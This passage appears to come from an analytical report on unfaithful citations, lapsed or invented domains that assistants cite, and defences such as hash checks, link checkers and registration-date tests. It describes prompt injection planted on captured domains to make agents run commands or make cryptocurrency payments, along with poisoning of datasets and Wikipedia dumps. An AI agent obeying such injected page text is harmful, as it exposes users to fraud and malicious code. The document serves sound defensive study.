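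Retrieved pages clearly influence many answers, since false documents lowered accuracy in the *RAGSTRESS* experiment. But an unfaithful citation becomes a practical problem when the page changes, because a model that relies on memory will keep giving the old answer with a link to a page that now contradicts it.

### An accurate answer whose source changes

Suppose a different ferry company, still in business, runs its last boat at 18:40 until early November. On 5 October a traveller asks an assistant when the last boat leaves. The assistant fetches the company's timetable, answers "18:40" and cites the page. On 5 November the company replaces the timetable at that address with its winter one, which lists the last boat at 17:15.

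| Question | Check on 5 October | Check on 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Does the address work? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it exist when the assistant answered? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the page support "18:40"? | Yes | No |
| Did the answer come from the page? | Yes | Yes, but the page no longer contains the evidence |

Suppose an assistant correctly reports a time from an online timetable on 5 October, and the timetable later changes. An auditor who follows the link in November will find a working page on the right topic with a different time, just as if the assistant had misread the timetable. An archived copy from 5 October could show which happened. Two matching copies, one from shortly before that date and one from shortly after, would be nearly as good. The most direct evidence is the text that the assistant fetched, with the time of the fetch, but readers usually get only the address.

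Suppose the model had taken "18:40" from its training data and cited the timetable without using it. On 5 October, every check a reader could make would give the same result as before. The company's edit makes it possible to test the citation, because a faithful answer should change when the relevant part of the page does. If someone asks again on 6 November and the assistant answers "17:15", the page probably affects its answers. If it still answers "18:40" and cites the timetable, it has either used its training data or read an old stored copy, and the time of the fetch would help to show which.

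Either way, a traveller who relied on the October answer in November would miss the boat. If the assistant had written "18:40, according to the timetable on 5 October", the answer would still be true, and the traveller would have had a reason to check again.

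## Field reports of assistants led to lapsed or false domains

A page on a captured domain can load normally and support the claim that cites it, so it can pass most citation audits. Security companies provide most of the evidence about who controls the domains that assistants lead people to. They choose their own test questions and sell protection against the dangers they find, so they have a reason to look where those dangers are common. Many of their figures also count opportunities for abuse, such as a vacant domain in search results, rather than cases where someone has used a domain to deceive.

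### Vacant domains in search results

In October 2026 the company AIR Security described an attack it calls "Web Hole", in which someone buys an abandoned domain that search engines still show to AI agents. According to *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites* (Lagonsin, 2026), the company's researchers compiled about 2,000 queries that an agent might plausibly make in an ordinary session and checked roughly 6,500 sites. They found 36 sites that still appeared in search results even though their domains were unregistered and anyone could buy them.

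Antipov (2026) reports in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* ("The domain has died, but the search engine remembers it") that two of the vacant domains, pyquestions.com and thestackoverflow.com, came up for queries about a Python error and about AngularJS, a tool for building web applications.

The 36 vacant domains make up about 0.55% of the sites, but their share of search results could be different, because each site counts once whether it appeared in one result list or hundreds. The share of queries affected is also uncertain. It is at most 1.8% of the 2,000 if each vacant domain came up for only one query, but it could be higher if some came up for several.

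All 36 domains were vacant, so an attacker could have registered them. An agent that tried to open one would have got an error, because the name had no server behind it. Antipov points out that AIR shows how an attacker could use vacant domains but presents no evidence of mass break-ins through them. A search for vacant domains, like a survey of dead links, misses those that someone has already bought, which are the ones that could do harm. The count of 36 is therefore a poor guide to how many captured domains the same queries would have returned.

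### How a search result outlives the site

Neither a search engine's index nor its ranking of pages, which rests partly on links from other sites, depends directly on who holds the domain. Suppose a programmer's help site closes and its registration lapses:

1. The index keeps the site's titles and snippets until the crawler returns and the search engine drops the dead pages.
2. Other websites keep their links to it, so the old addresses may still rank well.
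3. A buyer registers the domain and puts new text at one of those addresses.
4. An agent searches for an error message, sees the old snippet and opens the page, which now contains the buyer's text.

When the crawler next visits, it replaces the old snippet with the new text. The page may keep much of its rank if the buyer stays on the same subject. Lagonsin describes a second route, in which an attacker builds up a new site until it ranks well and then changes its content. According to AIR, buying a dead site is easier.

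An assistant that reads cached pages might get the harmless old version for a while after the domain changes hands. It might also keep reading the malicious version after someone has taken the site down.

The buyer of a lapsed domain can include instructions for the agent in the page's text, such as a command to run. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. Antipov describes how the instructions can reach the agent in Anthropic's Claude, where a language model summarises the fetched page before the agent sees it. The summary can include the attacker's instructions along with the useful content, and the user may never see the original wording.

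The possible damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An assistant that only answers questions might give a traveller the wrong ferry time. One with a saved payment card might buy a ticket from the fake ferry site, and one with access to a computer's command line might run the attacker's code. If the agent is also working unsupervised, nobody is there to notice that the page looks wrong.

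*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Anyone can put such text on a newly registered domain or a hacked site, so its existence is weak evidence of how often attackers use lapsed domains.

*SafeSearch* (2025) reports an academic test of what happens when search results include a bad page. In 300 test cases covering five kinds of risk, researchers added a website written by a language model to otherwise genuine search results. They tested 15 models with three ways of connecting a model to search, and found the agents highly vulnerable overall. Because the researchers added the bad pages themselves, the test can't show how often agents encounter such pages.

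### Eight search services

AIR tried to measure that in its WebSec Benchmark, published on 23 November 2026. *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. The company started with 8,684 recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in open-source software, and kept the 850 that involved the most searching. For each of these it wrote 50 searches that a developer or agent might make. It then sent 4,719 queries to eight services that supply search results to programs, including Brave, Perplexity and You.com, and checked more than 282,000 results.

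AIR made 37,752 searches if every service received every query. In 534 of them, or 1.4%, the results included content already known to be malicious. The rate ranged from 0.8% to 2.2% across services. AIR also reports 1,026 exposures to the broader category of "malicious or risky" content, or about one for every 275 results.

The test's published totals combine all six attack patterns in AIR's classification, which include hidden instructions and misspelled package names as well as "web hole". Lapsed domains could therefore account for most of the 534 searches or for none.

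AIR's main example is a malicious page that someone had built to rank first for searches about cryptocurrency projects, so it doesn't depend on a lapsed domain either. The page was linked to a repository called SolanaCry, and AIR connected its payload to known malware campaigns. The download link had already stopped working, so the page could no longer deliver the payload, and the researchers recovered it from a web archive.

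The choice of sessions may have raised the rates, because agents that search a lot are often stuck on unusual problems, which fewer reliable pages cover. AIR also wrote the queries itself, so they imitate real searches, though it based them on real work. Counting only known threats may have lowered the rates by missing domains that attackers had bought recently. Outsiders can't check the size of either effect because AIR hasn't released the queries or the scanner.

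*Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, an academic paper by Luo, Peng and colleagues, supports the general finding. It reports that AI search engines quoted malicious content and cited malicious websites, but it does not answer the question about lapsed domains.

### Old charities and defunct shops

The clearest cases of assistants citing reused domains come from the search marketer James Brockbank. TechRadar reports that ChatGPT answered a question about no-deposit casino bonuses by citing the former domain of a defunct arts charity. The BBC, CNN and Bloomberg had linked to the charity, whose old domain now promotes gambling. Another site, once affiliated with a United Nations youth coalition, had become a page for "casinos not on GamStop". GamStop is the British scheme that lets people with a gambling problem bar themselves from betting sites, so such a page could harm them.

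These cases show more than a potential risk, since the domains already had new uses and ChatGPT had cited the charity's. However, they are individual examples, and Brockbank also found gambling pages on hacked sites that still belonged to their original owners. A citation of a respectable organisation's domain doesn't show whether the domain has a new owner or the site was hacked.

Scammers can also exploit a defunct business without taking over its old domain. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer, went into administration in January 2026, and the clothing company Next absorbed it. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) recounts that the scam-checking service Ask Silver later found cloned Russell & Bromley shops among ChatGPT's shopping results, with names including "therussellbromleyofficial" and "russellandbromleylondon". The shops offered discounts of up to 80%, took orders, delivered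 nothing and stole customers' payment details.

In this case people trusted the brand, and the scammers used it on new domain names. Ask Silver suggests that they took advantage of the retailer no longer having an official website. Scammers don't need the official site to be gone, though, because Ask Silver also found clones of Dunelm, a furnishings retailer that is still trading.

Anna Jones of Ask Silver thought that someone might have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT. Web search is a simpler explanation, since an assistant can find a new shop without any change to its training data. OpenAI's reported response is more consistent with that explanation. According to Particle.news' *ChatGPT Returned Links to Convincing Fake Retail Sites*, the company removed the flagged pages from ChatGPT's index. The same summary mentions a Tom's Guide reporter who described a personal loss after following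 a link that an AI had recommended. Most of the other reports identify no victim.

In a larger test in November 2026, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, with questions such as which websites were best for buying a brand's products and whether the brand had regional sites. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These rates cover a mixture of problems.

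Of the answers that showed a risky shopping site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, roughly one answer in twenty recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned in 24% of its answers that showed one, which would leave a warning rate of about 3% for the other two chatbots together.

"Risky" covered sites that impersonated existing retailers, sites that revived defunct ones and shops that sold knockoffs. The rates therefore don't measure how often chatbots recommended a defunct retailer's imitator, let alone the retailer's original domain under a new owner. Questions about small brands or regional sites produced risky answers more often. This may be another form of the Russell & Bromley problem, because an impostor can set up a German site for a brand that doesn't have one.

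### Placeholder names in code and agent instructions

Programmers often put a placeholder domain in sample code and expect the reader to replace it. The internet's naming authorities reserve example.com for this purpose, so nobody can buy it. Many programmers make up a domain instead, which may already belong to someone or be available for anyone to register.

Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that in September 2026 Manifold Security found placeholder domains redirecting some visitors to scams. The domains appeared in 359,000 files on GitHub and in 349 agent skills, which are sets of instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. Manifold observed the redirects on Apple's macOS. They were cloaked, meaning that only selected visitors saw them, so someone who checks a domain from a different system may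 see nothing wrong.

This is active deception, whereas the domain names in the Web Hole study were vacant. But 359,000 is a count of files, and GitHub holds many copies of the same projects. Neither that figure nor the count of 349 skills measures how many people or agents opened the addresses. An agent that runs a sample unedited could request the placeholder address immediately, but it might never request one that appears only in a comment.

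A placeholder domain can cause trouble even if it never lapsed. In many cases, a writer probably assumed that a name didn't exist, and someone else registered it. Language models can cause the same problem by inventing names, and can do so far more often than the writers of sample code.

### Names that models invent

The security company Netcraft tested this in 2025 by asking a model where to log in to 50 brands, in the plain language a customer might use. Cybersecurity News' *AI Tools Direct Users Phishing Sites* identifies the model as GPT-4.1. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* gives these results for the 131 hostnames (site names) that it returned:

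| Who controlled the name | Share |
|---|---|
| The brand | about two thirds |
| Nobody, or an owner who had parked it or left it inactive | nearly 30% |
| An unrelated business | 5% |

Only the unregistered names in the middle group are available to any buyer, although Netcraft describes the whole group as open to takeover. A parked domain already has an owner, who may want to sell it, keep it or use it for a scam.

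A count of distinct names doesn't support the company's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. If the model gave 99 customers the correct bank address and the hundredth an invented one, half of the distinct names would be wrong. The result is also old, and more recent assistants with web search mostly cite addresses they have found. But search doesn't remove the danger. Cybersecurity News reports that Perplexity sent a user to an existing fake Wells Fargo page, which its search could presumably have found.

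Unit 42, the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, published a much larger study in 2026 of what it calls "phantom squatting". An attacker finds web addresses that models tend to invent for a company, registers one and waits for visitors. The idea comes from "slopsquatting", in which attackers register the names of software packages that models make up.

Unit 42 defines a phantom domain as a hallucinated one that "an adversary has or could weaponize", which includes both domains already used in attacks and domains that attackers could still exploit. Its researchers asked models about numerous brands and collected millions of links. *Phantom Squatting* (Callahan, 2026) reports 250,000 invented domains that nobody had registered and 13,229 links confirmed as malicious. If "millions" means at least two million, the malicious links made up less than 0.7% of the links collected. There may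 be fewer malicious domains than malicious links, since several links can lead to the same domain.

SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) adds that different models often invent the same domain names. This makes the attack practical, because an attacker can question one model and expect users of another to receive the same address. It also lets defenders predict which names are at risk.

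On 8 March 2026, Unit 42's system flagged a domain name resembling that of a national postal service's online marketplace. By 31 March, an attacker had registered the domain and installed a phishing kit, a ready-made set of pages for stealing customers' details. SC Media mentions a second case, involving a name that resembled a bank's.

The order of events shows that the prediction was useful, but it doesn't prove that the attacker got the name from a model. Phishers have long chosen names that sound like a company's own, and a model asked for a plausible address tends to produce the same kind of name. Records of visitors arriving from AI assistants would be better evidence, as would the attacker's conversations with a model.

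### The same misplaced trust, with different remedies

Someone who buys a lapsed or invented domain gets visitors who think they are going to a different site. Visitors to a lapsed domain trust it because of its earlier use, which is called residual trust. An invented domain has no earlier use, so its visitors are trusting the assistant that supplied the name. The remedies differ because the wrong address has a different source in each case.

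| Kind of name | Why an assistant gives or opens it | Who can prevent it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed and re-registered | Old links and index entries still lead to it | The owner can keep renewing it; search services can discard its old rank when the owner changes |
| Imitation of a shop | Search finds a page that claims to represent the brand | The brand or its successor can keep an official page and report clones |
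| Placeholder | Sample code or agent instructions contain it | Writers can use a reserved name |
| Invented by a model | The model generates a plausible address | The assistant can check the address before giving it; the brand can register the likeliest names |

Even a model that never invented an address would still follow search results to a captured domain. A perfect record of domain ownership would show no change of owner for a phantom domain registered for the first time. Security staff also can't simply patch phantom squatting because, as CircleID points out, it doesn't arise from a software bug.

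Registering names in advance works only for a short list. At $10 a year each, the 250,000 vacant names Unit 42 reported would cost $2.5 million annually, and models could generate others. Renewing an old domain is much cheaper for its owner, but a company that has gone out of business may have nobody left to pay for it.

Treating recently registered domains as suspect would help with several of these problems, because most clones, phantom domains and names bought after deletion have recent creation dates. It would miss expired domains that changed hands at auction and kept their old creation dates, and it would penalise every legitimate new website. Defences would need to be tested to find out whether screening can do better.

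### How often this happens

These reports show that assistants encounter every kind of name in the table and that criminals already use some of them, but not how often an ordinary user gets a harmful one. AIR's first study counted sites and its second counted searches, while Podqi counted answers, Netcraft counted hostnames, and Manifold counted files. Because these denominators differ, the figures can't be meaningfully averaged or combined into a common rate.

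The choice of queries is a bigger obstacle to estimating the overall risk. A chatbot that shows risky shops in 8% of answers about where to buy 151 brands might show them in far fewer of its answers overall, since most questions have nothing to do with shopping. The rate could be much higher for people looking for a closed retailer. To estimate the overall risk, researchers would have to sample questions at random from those that people and agents ask, then check who controlled each domain at the time.

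The size of that sample depends on how rare the problem is. To measure a rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, a researcher would need roughly 9,500 randomly chosen queries. If only one answer in 10,000 led to a re-registered domain that someone was using to deceive, a sample of that size would have a 39% chance of containing no cases. The researcher would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A risk that small could still affect many people because so many use these assistants.

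The companies that run the assistants have the logs to do this. Outside researchers could start with donated conversations, such as those Amani and colleagues used to audit citations. Donors aren't a random sample of users, but their questions are real. Researchers would still need to compare each domain's registration history with the date of the answer and check what the domain's owner was showing visitors at that time.

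## Tests of the available defences

Dataset compilers can publish a fingerprint of every file or store the files themselves. Companies that run assistants can test links before showing them, keep a record of what the assistant read, and check whether a domain has changed owners. Researchers have tested only some of these defences. For the rest, the evidence is a calculation or a record of who uses them.

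### Checking a file against its hash

A hash check protects the users of a URL list when a domain's new owner replaces a file. Carlini and colleagues propose adding a third item to each pair (url, c): the hash h = H(x), where x is the file that the compiler received and H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. For the ferry photograph, the check works like this:

1. The compiler downloads the photograph and runs SHA-256 on its bytes. The result is a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits.
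2. The compiler publishes that number beside the address and the caption.
3. Years later, a user's download program requests the address, receives a file x′ and calculates H(x′).
4. If H(x′) equals h, the program keeps the file. Otherwise it discards it.

Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a domain's new owner can't get a replacement past the check. At 32 bytes each, hashes for all 5.8 billion images in LAION-5B would take up only about 190 gigabytes. The images themselves took up 240 terabytes, over a thousand times as much, according to the Python Package Index (PyPI) page for *img2dataset*, the most popular download tool.

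The main drawback is lost data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues compared the files from the first download of Conceptual Captions 3M, in 2018, with what the same addresses now returned.

| Result in 2023 | Images | Share of the original set |
|---|---|---|
| No longer online | 0.4 million | 12% |
| Online, but the hash differs | 1.8 million | 55% |
| Online, and the hash matches | 1.1 million | 33% |
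| Total | 3.3 million | 100% |

A user who kept only files with matching hashes would lose two thirds of the dataset. Link rot removes 12% of the dataset whether or not hashes are checked. The hash check discards another 1.8 million files, or 62% of those that still download.

Very few of the files the check discards are likely to be attacks. In 2022 about 34,000 of the listed images were on expired domains, and an attacker could have bought control of about 2,600 of them for $1,000. The check rejects nearly 700 changed files for every image an attacker could have controlled this way. The third of files that remain may also be unrepresentative, because they come disproportionately from sites that never reprocess their pictures.

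The loss should be smaller for users who download soon after the compiler does. If matching files had disappeared at a constant rate over the five years, about 80% would still have matched after the first year.

A hash check shows only whether a downloaded file matches the one that was hashed. If the compiler calculates the hash after a domain has changed owners, the check will accept the new owner's file and reject the original. This could affect LAION's lists. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that the association discarded its images after computing their CLIP embeddings. Unless it had already recorded the hashes, they must be calculated from a later download.

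### Why a looser hash doesn't stop an attacker

A perceptual hash describes what a picture looks like instead of its exact bytes. A simple version shrinks the picture to 64 grey squares and uses one bit for each to record whether it is lighter or darker than average. Resizing the ferry photograph would change few of those bits, so a program could accept any file whose hash differs from the published one in, say, five bits or fewer. The program would then keep many of the 1.8 million changed images and still reject an advertisement that had replaced a photograph.

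But an attacker can design a replacement picture to pass the perceptual hash check. The attacker knows the published hash and can run the hash function. Starting with a poisoned picture, the attacker alters a few pixels, calculates the hash, keeps the alteration if more bits now match the published hash, and repeats until the hash is within the limit. The method fails against SHA-256 because changing a single pixel scrambles the whole hash, so the attacker can't tell whether an alteration helped. With a perceptual hash, small changes in the picture cause small changes in the hash. The check needs this property to tolerate resizing, but the attacker can use it to measure progress.

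Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent poisoning, citing earlier attacks that fooled such hashes. Perceptual hashes are still useful against content drift, where nobody is trying to evade them.

### Who publishes hashes and who checks them

Of the ten datasets Carlini and colleagues examined, only PubFig and FaceScrub came with cryptographic hashes, and most users ignored the hashes. Neither dataset had an official download program. For each, only one of the six most popular unofficial programs could verify the hashes, and the one for PubFig required running a separate script.

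The researchers then wrote to all the maintainers. Six more lists gained SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. That left only VGG Face and COYO-700M without hashes. The researchers also added a verification option to img2dataset and published backup hashes for datasets where they had nearly original files.

However, img2dataset checks files against their published hashes only if the user turns that option on. According to its PyPI page, the tool saves a SHA-256 hash of every file by default, but verification is optional, for people who want to be "extra safe". The page also warns that some of the rejected images are still good. The number of lists with hashes is therefore a poor guide to how many downloads anyone has checked. A team that skipped the check can still use the saved hashes to run it later without downloading everything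 again.

The page's sample command uses MD5, an older hash function. Since 2004, researchers have been able to create two different files with the same MD5 hash. They still have no practical way to match the hash of a file somebody else made, as the buyer of a lapsed domain would have to. MD5 is riskier if the attacker controlled the address when the compiler collected it, because the attacker could have prepared a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash.

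Users also have to trust whoever publishes the list. A dishonest or hacked maintainer could give some users a different list, with hashes to match. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of every address, caption and hash, modelled on the public logs of website security certificates.

None of these defences helps with a broad text crawl, which has no trusted first version to compare against. For such data, the researchers suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would need to control many of them. That would exclude much legitimate material, including anything published only by a small ferry company.

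### Storing the files

A compiler who stores the files doesn't have to choose between losing data and trusting changed files, because link rot, content drift and new domain owners can't affect a copy the compiler already holds. The main obstacle for most web images is legal, since the compiler would be distributing billions of pictures that belong to other people. LAION answers a question about copyright by describing its datasets as simply indexes to the internet. Many organisations could afford the storage, as 240 terabytes would cost about $5,500 a month at a typical cloud price of $23 per terabyte a month.

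*Public Domain 12M* avoids this problem by including only pictures whose source marks them as public domain or releases them under CC0, a licence that waives copyright. The company Spawning collected 38 million images from museums, libraries, Wikimedia Commons and the nature site iNaturalist, and kept the 12.4 million that best met its standards for size, safety and appearance. Amazon's sponsorship programme for open data pays for the hosting. This also saves the museums money, because with a URL list every new user downloads the pictures from the original hosts at the hosts' expense.

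The restriction makes the dataset much smaller and less varied. LAION-5B lists about 470 times as many images. Public-domain collections also contain more old and Western material, so the dataset has few images of current phones or cars. The legal advantage is limited too, because Spawning can't guarantee that every source applied the right licence and advises users to check for themselves. Its first release left out all of the sources' own descriptions because some institutions license parts of them more strictly than the images.

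A stored copy also preserves whatever was wrong with the file when it was copied. To reduce this risk, Spawning waited two weeks between reading the records of Wikimedia Commons and iNaturalist and downloading the pictures, so that the sites' volunteers had time to remove bad uploads. The filters it later ran for sexual and derogatory content flagged fewer than 0.05% of the 38 million images. The rate is probably low more because Spawning chose moderated sources than because of the delay, which it did not test separately.

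When a user reports a picture, the hosting platform hides it until someone has reviewed it, and a changelog records what happened to each item. The platform can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, but those people can check the changelog to find out what to delete.

### Making Wikipedia's dumps harder to time

Someone who wants a bad edit in a Wikipedia dump has to make it shortly before the dump copies the article. Carlini and colleagues propose two ways to make this harder. They estimated the effect of both from past edits but did not test them on real dumps.

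In one version, Wikipedia would copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker couldn't predict when any article's turn would come. If editors undo a bad edit after an average of Δ = 2.5 hours and the dump lasts D = 24 hours, the share of articles protected is

1 − Δ/D = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

The remaining 10% is higher than the 6.5% success rate estimated for the attack on the existing, predictable dumps, but the two figures can't be used to calculate how much random order would help, or to conclude that it would make things worse. The 6.5% is a deliberate minimum, calculated by counting every doubtful case as a failure, while the 10% is based on the assumption that all bad edits last for the average time. An attacker with many accounts could also repeat the edit throughout the day.

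The alternative is to copy each article, hold the copy for a day and then apply any corrections that trusted editors have made since. On English Wikipedia, editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave about 10% of them in the copies. Only trusted editors' corrections should count, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text.

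Both methods would work less well for obscure articles and small language editions, which fewer people watch. Neither would catch an edit that looks reasonable to a human editor but is meant to influence a model. Both would slow down the dump, and the second would also need a system for deciding whom to trust. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the dumps. Wikipedia's edit history is public, so developers can look up which edits in a dump were soon reverted and restore the earlier text themselves, without waiting for Wikimedia to change the dumps.

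### Letting a model check its own links

For citations, the best-documented defence is urlhealth, an 83-line program by Rao and colleagues. It requests an address and gives it one of four labels:

- **live**, if the server returns a 200
- **dead**, if it returns a 404 and the Wayback Machine has a copy
- **likely hallucinated**, if it returns a 404 and the Wayback Machine has no copy
- **unknown**, for any other response or a failed connection.

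The researchers gave three models 435 questions from ExpertQA and let them check their links with urlhealth, replace the bad ones and check again. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched and checked in the same turn, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an answer and then checked it.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-resolving links without urlhealth | 16.0% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
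| Non-resolving links with urlhealth | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Links labelled unknown | 19.7% | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Average rounds of correction | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |

The drop is large for all three models, but the final rates count only links that urlhealth confirmed as broken. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of unknown links in a full browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, another 1% to 2% of each model's links would be dead, which for Gemini is many times the share that urlhealth confirmed.

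The published breakdown also gives GPT-5.1 a higher rate than the 0.6% in the table, with 0.6% of its links labelled dead and another 1.8% likely hallucinated. The breakdown covers every address the model proposed, whereas the table's figure covers final answers, so GPT-5.1 may have removed some bad links before answering.

The size of the improvement depends on the starting point too. GPT-5.1's 16.0% is almost twice its rate in the researchers' main audit, while Claude's 4.9% is about half its rate there. The models may also have improved their scores by citing less. Rao and colleagues did not test whether the remaining links supported the answers, so a model that replaced a relevant dead page with an irrelevant live one would have counted as a success.

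The tool helped a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, much less. 7.5% of its links were still not live after checking, and it kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds. A developer could avoid this by using ordinary software to remove flagged links, rather than relying on the model to act on warnings. For a link labelled dead, the software could offer the archived copy instead of deleting a genuine source.

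### When a link works but the page is wrong

Because urlhealth relies on status codes, it would pass the ferry company's old address once the new owner's gambling site loads there. Soft 404s and parking pages also pass. A model that keeps replacing links until every one is live may even favour such pages over links that correctly return an error.

Requesting a random address on the same site, as Zhang did, catches some of these cases. To check whether the page is the right one, a program has to compare its content with, for example, the text the assistant read or a description of the source.

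*Paper2Data* (You, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that uses descriptions to find datasets online. The paper presents a catalogue of urban datasets mentioned in scientific articles, and many of the links in those articles no longer worked. The system writes a short description of each dataset, searches the web for it and has a language model judge the results. It adds a new link only if the model is confident, and otherwise keeps the reference to the article.

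Human experts identified the 307 datasets in the test set. The system extracted links for 173 of them, of which 110 were valid. After the search, 221 datasets had a valid link. The experts found links for 199 datasets in the same articles, and 187 of those were valid, so link rot did not cause all the original failures. The system had probably copied some addresses wrongly or picked the wrong ones.

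You and colleagues counted a link as correct if its description matched the dataset. This standard is good enough for a catalogue, but a newer edition of the same data could have the same description but different numbers. Repairing a dead link this way can therefore introduce content drift.

### Keeping what the assistant read

An assistant's operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by saving the retrieved text with each answer. A useful record would contain:

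- the address, including where any redirects led
- the passage that the model received
- the time of the fetch, and the age of the copy if it came from a cache
- a hash of the passage.

If a ferry timetable changes in November, such a record shows whether the assistant read "18:40" in October. The passage is the most important part of the record, because a hash alone can show that the text has changed but not what it was before. The hash should cover the extracted passage instead of the whole page, because advertisements and scripts would change the page's hash almost every day.

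Storing the passages for each answer would be cheap. With ten passages of 2,000 characters per answer, a million daily answers would need about 20 gigabytes a day, or roughly 7 terabytes a year. Copyright and privacy are harder problems. Publishers may object to a permanent collection of their text, and the records could reveal what users had asked about.

In Amani and colleagues' audit, saved search results showed that an archive-based test had wrongly labelled more than 3,000 addresses from ChatGPT as hallucinated.

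A company could still alter its own records after a complaint. Sending each day's hashes to an independent timestamping service can make such changes detectable. Even an unaltered record can't prove that a model used the passage it cites, because the model may receive the passage and then answer from memory.

### Links that carry an archived copy

Readers seldom have access to an operator's records, but an author can give them something similar by citing an archived copy along with the original page. Robust Links, a convention from the research group behind the term "reference rot", includes the original address, the date of the citation and the address of the archived copy in the link. If the chosen archive shuts down or loses its readers' trust, they can use the original address and the date to search for a copy elsewhere.

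Perma.cc, an archive run by a Harvard library group, copies a page when an author requests it and returns a short permanent link. Courts and law journals are among its main users, and institutions like these can use it for free. Most other people have to pay after a few links. A reference that gives only the short link depends on a single archive, so it's safer to print the original address as well.

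Wikipedia has adopted archived links on the largest scale. InternetArchiveBot tests the links in articles and adds a Wayback Machine copy when a link fails repeatedly. In 2018 the Internet Archive reported that the bot and human volunteers had repaired more than nine million links across 22 language editions. "Repaired" here means that a copy was attached, and nobody checked all those copies against what the original editors had read.

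The time of capture matters because many archived copies can't be matched to the page as it was when someone cited it. An author can avoid this problem by saving the page on the day of citing it. A bot that reacts to an error years later has to use whatever copy exists.

Like urlhealth, InternetArchiveBot misses re-registered domains that return a 200, because the links don't look broken. Wikipedia's citation templates therefore let editors mark a link as "usurped", which hides the original address and sends readers to the archived copy. Editors can also mark a link as "deviated" if the page still works but no longer supports the article. Both labels usually depend on a person noticing the change.

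An archived link may not lead to an accurate copy of a page, because archives sometimes combine files from different dates and their operators can alter captures. Archives also need access from publishers, which many news sites no longer give.

### Comparing the registration date with the collection date

The link checks above don't test who controls the domain. A simple test for a new owner compares the date the domain's current registration began (r) with the date the compiler collected the page or a search engine indexed it (t). If r is later than t, the domain has lapsed and somebody has registered it again since t, so the content may now come from a different owner.

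Suppose the ferry company registered its domain in April 2012, and a compiler collected the photograph on 12 June 2019. The company let the name lapse in 2024, and a stranger registered it on 3 February 2025. A user who downloads the list in 2026 finds that r is 3 February 2025, more than five years after t, and should reject the file. The table shows the test's results for other histories of this domain.

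| What happened to the domain | Current registration began | Result | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company kept renewing it | April 2012 | Keep | Yes |
| It lapsed, and a stranger registered it | February 2025 | Reject | Yes |
| It lapsed, and the company registered it again | June 2024 | Reject | No, a false alarm |
| A stranger bought it at auction before deletion | April 2012 | Keep | No, a missed transfer |
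| The company sold it privately | April 2012 | Keep | No, a missed transfer |
| Someone broke into the company's site | April 2012 | Keep | No, but the owner is the same |

The EchoLoc results suggest that treating every re-registered domain as malicious would cause many false alarms. Of the domains that customers had looked up, Muzammil and colleagues classified 56,795 as benign and 9,171 as malicious. Blocking them all would stop about six harmless sites for every malicious one, even with gambling sites counted as malicious.

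For a URL-list dataset, most of those six would not be false alarms, because even a harmless new site, such as the bakery's on the ferry company's old domain, won't return the picture that the caption describes. The only serious false alarms are domains that went back to their original owner, which should be rare, and domains whose new owner restored the same files.

It would be unfair for a search engine to block the bakery's site. The engine could keep the site in its results but ignore links that other websites made before r, since those links recommended the previous owner's pages.

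The number of ownership transfers that the creation-date test misses is unknown, and the test doesn't work for the many country domains without public creation dates. It also needs an accurate crawl date for each page, but some lists give only the range of years their crawls cover, such as 2014 to 2022 for CommonPool. Using 2014 as the crawl date would make the test reject every site that started after 2014 but before it was crawled, while using 2022 would make it miss domains that changed hands between being crawled and 2022.

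Registries limit how many records a person can request. At one request a second, checking the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M would take 65 days, although companies sell the same data in bulk. A user could save time by checking only the domains whose files failed the hash check. A changed file on a domain with an old registration date is probably a resized picture, and a perceptual hash could confirm that it looks the same. A changed file on a newly registered domain should be discarded. This combination might keep much of the data that a strict hash check discards, but it would miss some attackers who bought their domains at auction.

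### Search engines' rules on expired domains

In March 2024 Google added "expired domain abuse" to its spam policies. The rule prohibits buying an expired domain and reusing it mainly to manipulate search rankings with content of little value to users. Google's examples include casino material on a former primary school's site. Sites that break the rule may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google still allows genuine new sites on old domains, so it has to judge a site's purpose as well as the change of owner.

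There is little evidence of the rule's effect. Google said in April 2024 that its latest changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. This self-reported figure covers several kinds of spam and a broad change to Google's ranking system, so it can't be used to estimate what happened to expired domains.

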